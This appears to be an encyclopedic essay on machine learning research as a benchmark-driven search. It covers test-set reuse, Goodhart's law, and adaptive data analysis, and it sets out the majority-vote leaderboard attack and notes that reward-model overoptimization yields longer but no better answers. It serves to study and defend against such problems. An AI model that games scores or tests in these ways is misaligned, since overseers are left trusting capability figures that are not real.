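# Machine learning research as an optimization process aimed at benchmark scores

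## How shared tests came to steer machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire a skill from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Researchers call these programs models and compare them mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with test data and a scoring rule. Thousands of people in universities and companies try out designs, score them on the same few benchmarks, publish what scores best and start the next attempt from there. Together they are conducting a search steered by benchmark scores. How far the winning scores reflect real ability depends a good deal on how people treat the test data, and the field has mostly ignored the strict rule that textbooks give for this.

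### Training, validation and testing

Suppose a laboratory wants a model that sorts small colour photographs into ten kinds, including frogs, trucks and ships. It has 60,000 correctly labelled photographs, as many as CIFAR-10, one of the most heavily used benchmarks in the field. The laboratory puts 45,000 into a training set, 5,000 into a validation set and the remaining 10,000 into a test set.

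The model is a neural network, in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs ten scores, the highest of which counts as its guess. A training algorithm runs a batch of training photographs through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps, which form the inner loop, many thousands of times.

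Some choices, called hyperparameters, must be made before the inner loop starts, such as the number of layers in the network or the learning rate, which is the size of each nudge. Researchers usually set them by training the network several times with different values, scoring each result on the validation set and keeping the best. This trial and error over whole training runs is the outer loop. In a wider sense, the outer loop includes all the work researchers and laboratories do when they compare designs and finished models by score and build on the winners. A blog post, *train test split* (2025), gives a small example in which one researcher publishes a score on a test set, a second beats it with other settings, and so on. The post also mentions the field's joke name for this, "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard training algorithm.

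The laboratory needs three sets because a network can memorise the training photographs, which makes its accuracy on them nearly worthless as evidence. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained sixteen networks directly on the test data of two image benchmarks, and every one reached 100%. The validation score is better evidence, but once the laboratory has tried thirty settings and kept the one that did best on the 5,000 validation photographs, part of that setting's lead is luck. Only the test set is still unused. In the final step, which Raschka describes in a tutorial on model evaluation, the laboratory has the model predict the test labels and counts its mistakes.

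Say it gets 9,500 of the 10,000 right, or 95%. How far might that figure be from the truth? Let p be the chance that the model labels a fresh photograph of the same sort correctly. Each test photograph then contributes a 1 or a 0, with variance p(1 − p), and the average over n independent photographs has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022

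So the standard error is about 0.22 percentage points. A measured score falls within two standard errors of the true value roughly 95 times in 100, which puts the model's accuracy on such photographs between about 94.6% and 95.4%. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many photographs. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a paper on overfitting to test data, points out that the formula holds only if the model's makers never consulted the test set while building it.

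The University of Cambridge course handbook *Dataset splitting* gives an example of a student who repeatedly adjusts a method and tests it on the same 100 items. An existing method gets 68% of them right, and the student's method starts at 64%. The student changes a setting and gets 62%, keeps making changes, and reports 77% after eight experiments. With 100 items, the standard error at 64% is 4.8 points. If all eight versions had a true accuracy of 64% and made their mistakes independently, the best of them would still score about 71% on average, so luck alone could account for around half of the 13-point gain. With 10,000 items, picking the best of eight would add only about 0.7 points.

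The rule is therefore to use the test set once, after every choice is final. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) justifies this by asking, "if we overfit the test data, how would we ever know?" It concedes that people seldom discard test data after one use, because new data costs too much. The book's own experiments have no true test set, so the accuracies it reports are validation accuracies.

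Well-known research code also selects models on the same data used to report results. The organisers of ImageNet, a large image benchmark, withheld the official test labels, so researchers began reporting results on its validation set, which they were also using to make choices. Fregonara and colleagues list cases of this practice. The official example code for PyTorch, a standard programming library, scores the network on ImageNet's validation set after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. Facebook kept the version of its language model RoBERTa with the highest validation accuracy on GLUE, a set of language tasks, and reported that accuracy.

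### From speech recognition to language models

Ranking rival programs on shared data began as a way to reassure funders. In the 1960s John Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research on machine translation and found it prone to "glamor and deceit". His review all but ended the field's funding for decades. By the mid-1980s US agencies were wary of artificial intelligence in general. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed a way to reassure them about speech recognition research. The US standards institute NIST would prepare shared datasets, and Wayne would judge the funded teams by their scores.

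One product was TIMIT, a collection of 6,300 spoken sentences from 630 speakers, first released in December 1988 with separate training and test data. According to *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the history of such collections, many people credit Wayne's programme with starting a revolution in speech recognition. The chapter also quotes the speech researcher Kenneth Church, who said that, as a side effect, researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year "began to evaluate themselves every hour". Church called this hill climbing, and it is a faster version of the outer loop.

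Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that a 1987 DARPA speech benchmark made the AI methods of the day look bad and helped bring on a long funding winter. The chapter instead puts the winter first and presents the benchmark as a way out of it. The chapter's order seems safer because it draws on an article that Wayne co-wrote.

The computational linguist Mark Liberman later named the arrangement the common task framework. It needs public training data, a group of competitors, and a referee who runs each entry on test data that no competitor has seen. According to Liberman, error rates fall by a steady percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements, until they level off.

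The framework spread quickly, but often without the referee. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, followed in 1998, and its co-creator Yann LeCun kept an informal leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score, on a personal website. In February 1999 the error rates on it ranged from 12% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for the best model. Two other models had error rates of 0.8%, a difference of ten test images. The standard error at that level is about 0.08 percentage points, so readers could use the leaderboard to tell good methods from bad ones but could hardly tell which of the top three was best.

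Netflix was more careful in its $1 million contest to predict film ratings, which ran from 2006 to 2009 and drew 44,014 submissions. It used half of the secret ratings to calculate scores for the running leaderboard and the other half to choose the winner, so a team that had merely tuned its model to the leaderboard would have done worse on the ratings that decided the prize.

ImageNet made the method famous with a yearly competition, held from 2010 to 2017, that used 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat the other entries by a wide margin, and the field turned to deep learning, the use of networks with many layers. By then benchmarks were used for more than funding decisions, their original purpose. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces how they became the dominant way of evaluating models, with researchers justifying a new algorithm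 largely by showing that it beats the best previous score.

Language model researchers adopted the same practice. GLUE combined several language tasks into one score, and chief executives now cite scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, to shareholders. People also began to base broader claims on such scores. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) object that people treat ImageNet and GLUE as measures of general visual or linguistic ability, although any finite set of tasks is specific to its data and setting. This objection applies even when the scores are honest.

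### Four ways a score can exceed ability

Benchmark scores often overstate a model's ability, which here means how well it would do at the task the benchmark represents, on examples that played no part in building or choosing the model. Four things can inflate a score, and the photograph classifier can illustrate each.

The first is adaptive overfitting, the problem the textbook rule is meant to prevent. The laboratory scores two hundred versions of its classifier on the 10,000 test photographs and keeps each change that raises the score. Some changes help the classifier recognize frogs in general, while others happen to help only with the frogs in the test set. Although no version trains on the test photographs, information about them still shapes the classifier through the scores.

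Contamination is a cruder problem, in which the test photographs or their labels are in the training data and the network can memorise them. A laboratory can check for this when the training set is a fixed 45,000 photographs. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) notes that traditional benchmarking assumes a model trained from scratch on a specified portion of the data. A language model trained on a large part of the web does not fit this assumption, and its developers may not know which test questions were in its training data.

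A laboratory can also train toward the test without using any test items. If it knows that the benchmark consists of tiny photographs in ten categories, it can collect a million more like them and train on those. The classifier gets better at such pictures and would do well on a new test set built the same way, but it may be no better with the photographs people take on their phones. Of the four, this is the hardest to call misconduct, because practising a task is also how one learns it.

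Selective reporting happens after scoring, when a laboratory publishes only the best result from twenty variants, or mentions only the three benchmarks out of ten that went well. It overlaps with adaptive overfitting, since both keep the highest of many scores, but it does not depend on reusing a test set. If twenty classifiers with a true accuracy of 95% are each tested on a fresh set of 10,000 photographs, the best score will still be about 0.4 points too high on average. A reader who saw all twenty scores could allow for that. A prominent case involved the variants that companies privately tested on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes.

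Distribution shift is easy to confuse with all of these because it also makes a model do worse on new data than its published score would suggest. It is a difference between the kinds of data in two test sets, and it can occur without any gaming. If the new photographs are darker, or show more trucks from behind, a classifier that honestly scored 95% may drop to 88%. The data used to build MNIST contained such a shift. Census Bureau employees had written the digits meant for training and high school students the digits meant for testing, and the creators of MNIST mixed the two groups before splitting the data again. A lower score on new data can therefore have several causes, which made it hard to interpret results on the new test sets researchers later built for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

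### Hardt's puzzle

Despite all this, benchmarks apparently did not lead the field astray. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, whose book on the science of benchmarks came out in 2026, starts from that fact and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." In an earlier essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt points out that statisticians wanted test sets locked away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. More than 15,000 published papers report CIFAR-10 scores, and nobody has counted the unpublished runs behind them. The theory meant to justify benchmarks did not cover how researchers used them.

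The evidence that benchmarks worked is mostly about rankings. Models that rank higher on ImageNet also tend to rank higher on other image datasets. Researchers built ImageNot from noisy web data to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Accuracies do not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings are what benchmarks have reliably produced, which are less informative than measurements of ability but enough for a field to choose which design to build on next.

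Fregonara and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to measure how much test accuracy rises when hyperparameters are chosen on the test set. They tried thirty random hyperparameter settings for each of eight network designs on each of five benchmarks, and repeated this thirty times with fresh splits of the data, training 36,000 models. Each time, they picked the best setting once by validation score and once by test score, then compared the test accuracy of the two picks. Choosing on the test set added 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 to 2.8 points on three small GLUE tasks. When every design had this advantage, the ranking barely changed, and the top design stayed the same. When only one design had it, that design rose at least one place in 18 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark.

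This suggests that a single round of rule-breaking does little harm, provided everyone breaks the rule equally. It is weaker evidence about decades of rule-breaking. Trying thirty random settings, none chosen in light of the others, is a mild search compared with that of a field in which each paper builds on the last one's score. The CIFAR-10 designs also had scores far enough apart that their ranking was hard to change.

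Hardt attributes the past success mostly to luck and doubts that it will last. Models in the ImageNet era all trained on the same known data. Language models do not, so even their rankings are now in doubt, because a worse model may outrank a better one if its training prepared it better for the test.

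## In what sense the field is an optimizer

How long such luck can last depends partly on what kind of search the field conducts and how strongly it selects for high scores. Engineers have automated a small version of the outer loop, whose parts are easier to identify than those of a field of thousands of people.

### An automated version of the outer loop

In neural architecture search, a program, rather than a person, designs the network. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the method, divides it into three parts. The search space is the set of designs the program may consider, such as every network of up to twenty layers built from a fixed list of layer types. The search strategy picks the next design to try. Performance estimation predicts how well that design would do on unseen data, most simply by training it and scoring it on a validation set.

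The program therefore solves one problem inside another, as *Neural Architecture Search for Dense Prediction Tasks in Computer Vision* (2022) sets out. For each design A, the inner loop finds the parameters w*(A) with the lowest error on the training data. The outer loop looks for the design whose trained network has the lowest error on the validation data:

minimise Error_val(A, w*(A)) over A, where w*(A) minimises Error_train(A, w) over w

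Each step of the outer loop needs a full run of the inner loop, so the search takes a lot of computation. *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports that one program used 22,400 GPU-days on CIFAR-10, or about 61 years on a single GPU, the graphics chip on which most networks train. Another program needed 27 GPU-days. One way to save time is to predict a design's final score from the early part of its training.

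The same parts exist in the field at large:

| Part of the search | Architecture search | The field |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Designs from a fixed menu | Any model that someone can think of, program and afford to train |
| Source of proposals | A search algorithm | Researchers, who mostly alter published designs |
| Scoring | Accuracy on a validation set | Benchmark scores, often on a public test set |
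| Keeping and copying winners | The program stores the best designs and varies them | Conferences publish the best results, and other groups build on the code |

The field optimizes more loosely than a program does, and some of the differences affect how much anyone can trust the scores. Researchers see each other's test scores and react to them, whereas a program can choose by validation score without using the test set. Researchers also publish mainly the candidates that did well, while a program can log every one.

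*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay et al., 2021) also treats model development as an optimization process, in which researchers explore a "fitness surface". Where they end up depends on where they start and on the benchmarks that define the surface. Once a type of model gains recognition, more people study and tune it, and its scores rise further.

### Which definitions the field meets

*Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, says there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, although people tend to feel they can recognize one. The existing proposals differ on cases like machine learning research.

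*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the strictest definition, under which a system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything; its designer did the searching. A training algorithm and an architecture search program both meet the definition.

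A laboratory that tunes its models for one benchmark also meets the definition, since the scoring rule is computer code and the laboratory searches for models that score well under it. The field as a whole meets the definition only in part, because it contains many searches and many scoring rules, and no single rule ranks every model. Hubinger and colleagues also use the term meta-optimizer for a system whose task is to produce a good optimizer, for instance by tuning a training algorithm. The term fits the outer loop well when researchers compare training recipes.

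*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system by its behavior rather than its internal machinery. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so after a disturbance. A crew building a house is one example. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the crew rebuilds it, and the house still ends up matching the plan. Billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest.

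While a single benchmark is in use, the field behaves like the building crew. If one laboratory closed or withdrew its best model, its rivals would keep raising the top score, and such a system would produce the steady fall in error rates that Liberman described. The field is also easy to retarget, another property Flint discusses. After models matched human scores on SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, a second version gave researchers a new target, so over several decades the field has no fixed set of target states. The test is also lenient, since a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley passes it.

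Demski (2019) argues in *Selection vs Control* that people use the word optimization for two different activities. In selection, a process tries many options, gets feedback on each and outputs the best, so failed attempts waste only time. In control, the process has a single run and every decision affects the outcome, as with a heat-seeking missile. Comparing trained models by benchmark score is selection. Deciding what to train next is closer to control, because the money spent on a training run can't be recovered if the run fails. Demski expects such mixtures, and notes that a search becomes pure control as the resources needed to evaluate an option go to infinity. A laboratory that can afford to train hundreds of small networks but only one very large one does some of each.

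The field is thus an optimizing system in Flint's sense for as long as researchers focus on a benchmark, and a selection process in Demski's sense. It is not a single optimizer with one objective of its own.

### Counting the selection in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposes measuring optimization by how unlikely a random choice is to do at least as well. If the chance is p, the outcome represents log₂(1/p) bits of optimization. A one-in-a-million outcome represents 19.9 bits.

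On the same scale, choosing one of N candidates applies at most log₂ N bits of selection, because identifying one takes at most log₂ N yes-or-no answers. Doubling the number of candidates raises this limit by one bit. Choosing the best of the thirty settings in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment applies at most 4.9 bits, and choosing one of 1,000 candidates applies at most about 10.

The field can select much more strongly than that by building each round of models on the previous winner. Ten rounds of choosing 1 model out of 10 require training 100 models and can apply 33 bits of selection. A single round would need ten billion candidates to apply as many. If all ten rounds use the same test set, the winners can accumulate luck on that test set as well as ability.

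Bits are only a rough guide, though. A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure ignores how many trials a process needed. *How to measure optimisation power*, a later post, raises the question of what a million random tries would mean. This is a serious problem for machine learning, because the number of bits depends heavily on whether the starting point is a random string of code, which would not even run, or a competent student's first attempt, which may already be close to the best published model. The ceiling for choosing 1 of N avoids this problem, but it measures selection for the score, which includes luck.

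### How much of a winner's lead is real

In a simple model, each candidate's score is its ability plus noise, which is luck with the particular items in the test set. Ability and noise both follow normal distributions (bell curves), and the noise averages zero and is independent of ability. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts from the same model.

For normally distributed quantities, the best estimate of ability is a straight-line function of the score. The slope of the line is the covariance of ability and score divided by the variance of the score. Since noise is independent of ability, the covariance is just Var(ability), and the variance of the score is Var(ability) + Var(noise). So a candidate whose score is some distance above the average should, in expectation, have an ability above the average by this fraction of that distance:

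Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(noise))

This holds at every score, including the highest, so the fraction is also the expected share of the winner's lead that is real. It also applies to the winner's lead over the runner-up.

For the photograph classifier, with 95% accuracy on 10,000 test items, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.22 points, or a variance of about 0.0475. When a benchmark is new, the candidates may differ a lot. If their abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points, the real share of the winner's lead is 25 / 25.0475, or about 99.8%. Later, when everyone has copied the best design and is adjusting details, the standard deviation of their abilities may be only 0.2 points. On the same test set, the real share is then 0.04 / 0.0875, or about 46%, and more than half of the winner's lead is luck.

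The size of the lead depends on the number of candidates. With N draws from a normal distribution, the highest lands near the level t that one draw in N exceeds. The chance of exceeding t standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2), and setting this equal to 1/N gives t = √(2 ln N). The best of N draws therefore beats the average by about

σ√(2 ln N)

where σ is the standard deviation. The approximation runs high when N is small. For N = 20 it gives 2.4 standard deviations, against an exact figure of 1.9, and for N = 1,000 it gives 3.7 against 3.2. Because ln N is proportional to the number of bits, the lead grows only with the square root of the bits. Doubling it takes four times as many, which means going from a thousand candidates to about a trillion.

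If 1,000 candidates have abilities with a standard deviation of 0.2 points and scores with a standard deviation of 0.30, the winner should score about 0.96 points above the average, with about 0.44 of that due to ability and 0.52 to luck. Selection still helped, though the most able candidate would typically be 0.65 points above the average in ability, and it probably wasn't the winner. If all 1,000 had identical ability, the winner would still score about 0.7 points above the average. These figures treat each candidate's noise as independent, which overstates the luck when models tend to get the same photographs wrong.

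Picking the luckiest of a million candidates would not produce a five-point gap between score and ability on a test of 10,000 items, so a gap that large needs another explanation. Someone who deliberately exploited feedback from the test set could produce it with far fewer attempts.

### When the noise is not normal

The bell curve matters a great deal to these results. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same sum of goal and error, but ask how well the measure tracks the goal among the top candidates only. With normal errors the correlation falls to zero, though extremely slowly. As a rough rule, it stays usefully positive as long as the share of candidates kept is larger than

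exp(−Var(ability) / (2 Var(noise)))

When abilities have a spread of 5 points, this threshold is about 1 in 10¹¹⁴, which no search will ever reach. With a spread of 0.2 points it is about 66%, so even keeping the top half is too selective.

When large errors in a measure are much more common than a bell curve allows, selecting harder on that measure can make results worse. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the strong form of Goodhart's law. They suggest that for thick-tailed errors, even an overall correlation of 0.99 does not justify selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates.

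Chance variation in which photographs are in a test set does not behave like that, but leaked answers might. Suppose each of 1,000 classifiers has a 1-in-1,000 chance of having trained on the test photographs, which would add ten points to its score. There is a 63% chance that at least one did. If so, and if abilities differ by only a fraction of a point, a classifier that trained on the test photographs will win, and its ability will be hardly better than that of a classifier picked at random. Adding more classifiers makes this more likely.

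### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens. The model of ability plus noise describes only the mildest, which they call regressional, where selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. No choice of measure avoids this, but people can allow for it by shrinking the winner's lead by the fraction above.

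In the extremal variant, a measure that works over the ordinary range fails at the top. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A benchmark with wrong labels can fail in a similar way. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a model that identifies every photograph correctly scores 99%, and a model can score higher only by reproducing some of the mistakes. The wrong labels matter little when models score 80%, but a great deal on an old benchmark where, as Dehghani and colleagues put it, researchers are chasing the last 0.01%.

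In the causal variant, people act on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine students who take two tests. If their teacher drills them in test-taking, scores on one test may predict scores on the other less well than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes an equivalent for language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automatic judge may learn to reward length, and selecting the answers it scores highest then produces longer answers that are no better. Training toward the test can weaken the link between score and ability in this way. Contamination is more like a teacher changing the grades, because it raises the score without improving ability.

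The adversarial variant needs a second party with different aims. In the standard example, which may not be true, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Leaderboard organisers want to know which model is best, but a company may mainly want to come first, and can submit whichever private version of its model happened to score highest. A bigger test set reduces sampling noise but doesn't necessarily reduce any of these last three problems.

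### Many benchmarks and no central chooser

Researchers concentrate on a few of the thousands of benchmarks that exist, which weakens the objection that the field has too many scores to be treated as one search. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, analysed how 26,691 papers used datasets in 133 research areas, such as face recognition and image generation. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists apply to incomes. It is 0 if every dataset gets equal use and 1 if a single dataset gets all of it. In 2020 the median area's coefficient was 0.60, close to the figure for incomes in South Africa, the most unequal country in their comparison. After adjusting for the size and age of each area, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all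 use.

Researchers also often borrow these datasets from other areas. Only 7.49% of the image generation papers evaluated models on datasets made for image generation. A field can therefore concentrate on a few benchmarks that fit its goals poorly.

The study is limited as evidence about the present because its data end in June 2021. It also counts uses of datasets for training, not just testing. In language research, the rise in concentration was weaker, and its size and even its direction depended on the statistical model. The results are therefore better evidence that a few benchmarks steered image research up to 2020 than that a few benchmarks steer work on today's language models.

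Even a popular benchmark may not define a clear objective. SuperGLUE, a successor to GLUE, averages scores on eight language tasks. Dehghani and colleagues re-ranked about 55 models using each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models came first in at least one ranking, and the order of the top three or top five changed with almost every set. Nearly fifty models never came first, so the different sets evidently favored much the same group of strong models, but which of them ranked first depended on the tasks included. The designers of the benchmark therefore partly decided the winner when they picked the tasks.

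Averaging several tests reduces the effect of luck. If k tests are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the average has 1/k the noise variance of a single test. Multiple benchmarks protect readers from luck only if developers report all of them.

The lack of anyone in charge is a weaker objection. Natural selection has no central chooser either, and Demski counts it as a selection process. Flint argues that most optimizing systems have no central mind, and gives the example of a tree, which keeps growing towards its full size after losing branches although no part of it directs the rest. Decentralization still matters in practice, because a single organiser, such as Netflix in its contest, can count the entries and keep back half of the secret data, while nobody can do that for the whole field.

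### Hardware, money and fashion

Hardware and software, as well as benchmark scores, help decide which ideas survive. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software. Most of the components of deep learning existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poor at the matrix multiplications that neural networks need. The use of neural networks grew rapidly after researchers in the 2000s began training them on GPUs, chips built for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another group solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

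Specialized chips can also keep researchers from pursuing alternatives. Capsule networks, a design meant to handle rotated objects better, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips optimized for standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that chips tuned for Transformers, the design behind most language models, could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, an alternative that lacks efficient hardware.

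All this fits the picture of a search, but one in which hardware and money largely determine which models researchers can afford to try. The best benchmark score identifies a good model among those but reveals little about designs that nobody trained. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that the influence also runs the other way, because the dominant approach in research shapes the hardware that companies build. Hooker adds that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers invest in chips for methods that already have commercial uses.

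Fashion makes it even harder to judge ideas by their scores, because a popular design receives years of tuning that its rivals never get. The tuned model may also do better on new photographs, but that does not show that the underlying idea was better. Someone would have to tune the rival just as much to find out. Hooker acknowledges a similar problem with the hardware argument, since it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different machines.

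## How a reused test set can be exploited in the worst case

On a large test set, picking the best of many models inflates the winner's score only slightly. A developer who uses each score to design the next submission can inflate it far more. Since about 2014, theorists in a field called adaptive data analysis have studied how much more, and have devised ways of reporting scores that limit this inflation. Most of their results concern the worst case, in which the developer exploits the scores as effectively as possible.

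### Models chosen in advance

Suppose a laboratory settles on its models before anyone draws the test examples. For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the score on n examples differs from the true accuracy by more than ε:

chance of an error above ε ≤ 2e^(−2ε²n)

By the union bound, the chance that at least one of k models' scores is off by more than ε is no greater than the sum of the k separate chances, which is at most 2k·e^(−2ε²n). *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on leaderboards for machine learning competitions, starts from the same formula.

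With 10,000 examples and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives a maximum error of 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 points for a thousand and 3.0 points for a million. Because the exponential shrinks so quickly, 10,000 examples are enough to score about 10²⁰ models to within five points, and 20,000 are enough for more than 10⁴¹. If nobody reacted to the scores, laboratories would hardly ever need a new test set.

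### When models depend on earlier scores

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the model is fixed and the test examples are drawn at random. If a developer designs a second model in response to the first one's score, the second model depends partly on which examples happened to be in the test set. The inequality no longer applies to that model, so the union bound has no valid probability to add for it.

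One repair is to count every model the developer might have submitted. A score on n examples can take n + 1 values, from none right to all right. A developer with a fixed plan for reacting to scores therefore has at most (n + 1)^(k−1) possible kth submissions, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out. Each of these possible models is fixed in advance, so the union bound works again, but over a vastly larger number of models. The error it allows is roughly

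√(k ln n / 2n)

For ten submissions on 10,000 examples, the error bound is 6.6 points, compared with 1.7 points for ten models chosen in advance. For a thousand submissions it is 68 points, which is too loose to be useful. A loose bound leaves large errors possible, but proving that they can actually occur requires finding an attack.

### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that requires no data and no skill at the task. For a test set with 10,000 yes-or-no labels, the attacker submits 1,000 lists of random answers. A random list scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Whenever a list scores below 50%, the attacker reverses all its answers, which turns a score of 49.6%, for example, into 50.4%. The lists now average about 50.4%, because a normally distributed quantity is on average about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean. The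 attacker then combines the lists by majority vote on each label and submits the result.

On average, about 504 of the 1,000 lists have any given label right, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is wrong only if the number of correct lists falls at least four, or a quarter of a standard deviation, below average. The majority is therefore right about 60% of the time, and the final submission scores about 60%. On a new set of labels it would score 50%, because the attacker has learned only about these particular labels.

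The best single list out of the 1,000 would score only about 51.6%. Selection alone gains 1.6 points here, and combining the lists gains ten. Each score is a faint hint about all the labels at once, and the vote adds the hints together. As long as k is small compared with n, the vote beats chance by about

√(k/n) / π

Quadrupling the number of lists, k, doubles this lead, whereas the lead of the best single list grows only with the square root of the logarithm of k.

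Blum and Hardt's original version throws away the lists that score below half instead of reversing them, and would reach about 57% in this example. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, improve the attack by weighting each list according to its score. With weights proportional to each list's distance from 50%, the vote here would reach about 62%.

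In a simulation, Blum and Hardt ran their attack on 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The vote's score on those 4,000 kept improving with more submissions, while its score on the other 8,000 stayed near chance. The attacker did not need to know which labels counted. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places, but this gave little protection because the attack tolerates errors of up to about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for n = 4,000 labels. Rounding coarse enough to stop the attack would probably hide most of the real differences between good entries.

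An honest analyst can do much the same thing by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 20,000 records of random noise, each with 10,000 attributes and a yes-or-no label, and split them equally into a training set and a test set. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those that also did so in the test set, and built a classifier that took a vote of the 500 strongest. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50% on this data, yet the analyst's scored over 63% on both sets. The test score was inflated because the analyst had already used the same test set to check thousands of attributes, a step that looks like good practice.

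### How far a test set can stretch

The attack produces nearly as much error as the counting argument allows. Feldman and colleagues give the general result that the error can reach the order of √(k/n) for k adaptively chosen models, compared with √(log k / n) for models chosen in advance. Ignoring constants, a test set of 10,000 examples could therefore become worthless after about 10,000 submissions if the organiser publishes exact scores and the developer makes full use of them.

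Organisers can lower the worst-case error to about k^(1/4)/√n by adding a little random noise to each score. The same test set would then last for about n² submissions, or 100 million when n is 10,000.

Adding noise to the answers comes close to the limit for any practical method. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptively chosen questions from n examples. Each question is about the share of a population that has some yes-or-no property, and a model's accuracy is one such share. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about n², which matches what noise achieves. Both proofs assume, as most of modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert.

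The attacker in these proofs knows the population and tries to discover which members of it are in the sample. The method comes from a scheme for tracing pirated films, in which a distributor marks each customer's copy differently. Even if several customers mix their copies to hide the marks, the distributor can identify at least one of them from the illegal version. The attacker's questions serve as the marks. In Hardt and Ullman's proof, the attacker uses about n² questions to identify one example, then leaves it out of later questions and starts again. After about n rounds, the attacker has recovered almost the whole sample and can easily find a question on which the sample gives a badly wrong answer. Steinke and Ullman's scheme removes examples as it identifies them, so one run of about n² questions is enough. Encryption prevents the organiser from seeing how a question applies to members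 of the population outside the sample.

Hardly any developer could do this to a real benchmark, because it requires complete knowledge of the population the examples come from. The word "efficient" also matters, because an organiser with unlimited computing time could answer exponentially many questions unless each example has an enormous number of attributes. Hardt and Ullman mention genetic studies as a real example of such data, with hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome.

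### The reusable holdout

The simplest defence is to forbid researchers from reacting to scores. Scientists do this through pre-registration, specifying the whole experiment before they start. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) considers this too restrictive for modern data analysis and instead proposes changing what researchers learn from the test set.

Dwork and colleagues' procedure for this, Thresholdout, controls the developer's access to the test set. The developer can use the training data freely and then submits a classifier. Thresholdout compares the classifier's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the test set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, it returns the training accuracy, and the developer learns only that the test accuracy is close to it. If they differ by more, the developer has overfitted, and Thresholdout returns the test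 accuracy with random noise added. It also deducts one from a fixed budget and stops answering once the budget runs out. Thresholdout adds noise to the threshold too, so the developer can't work out its exact value.

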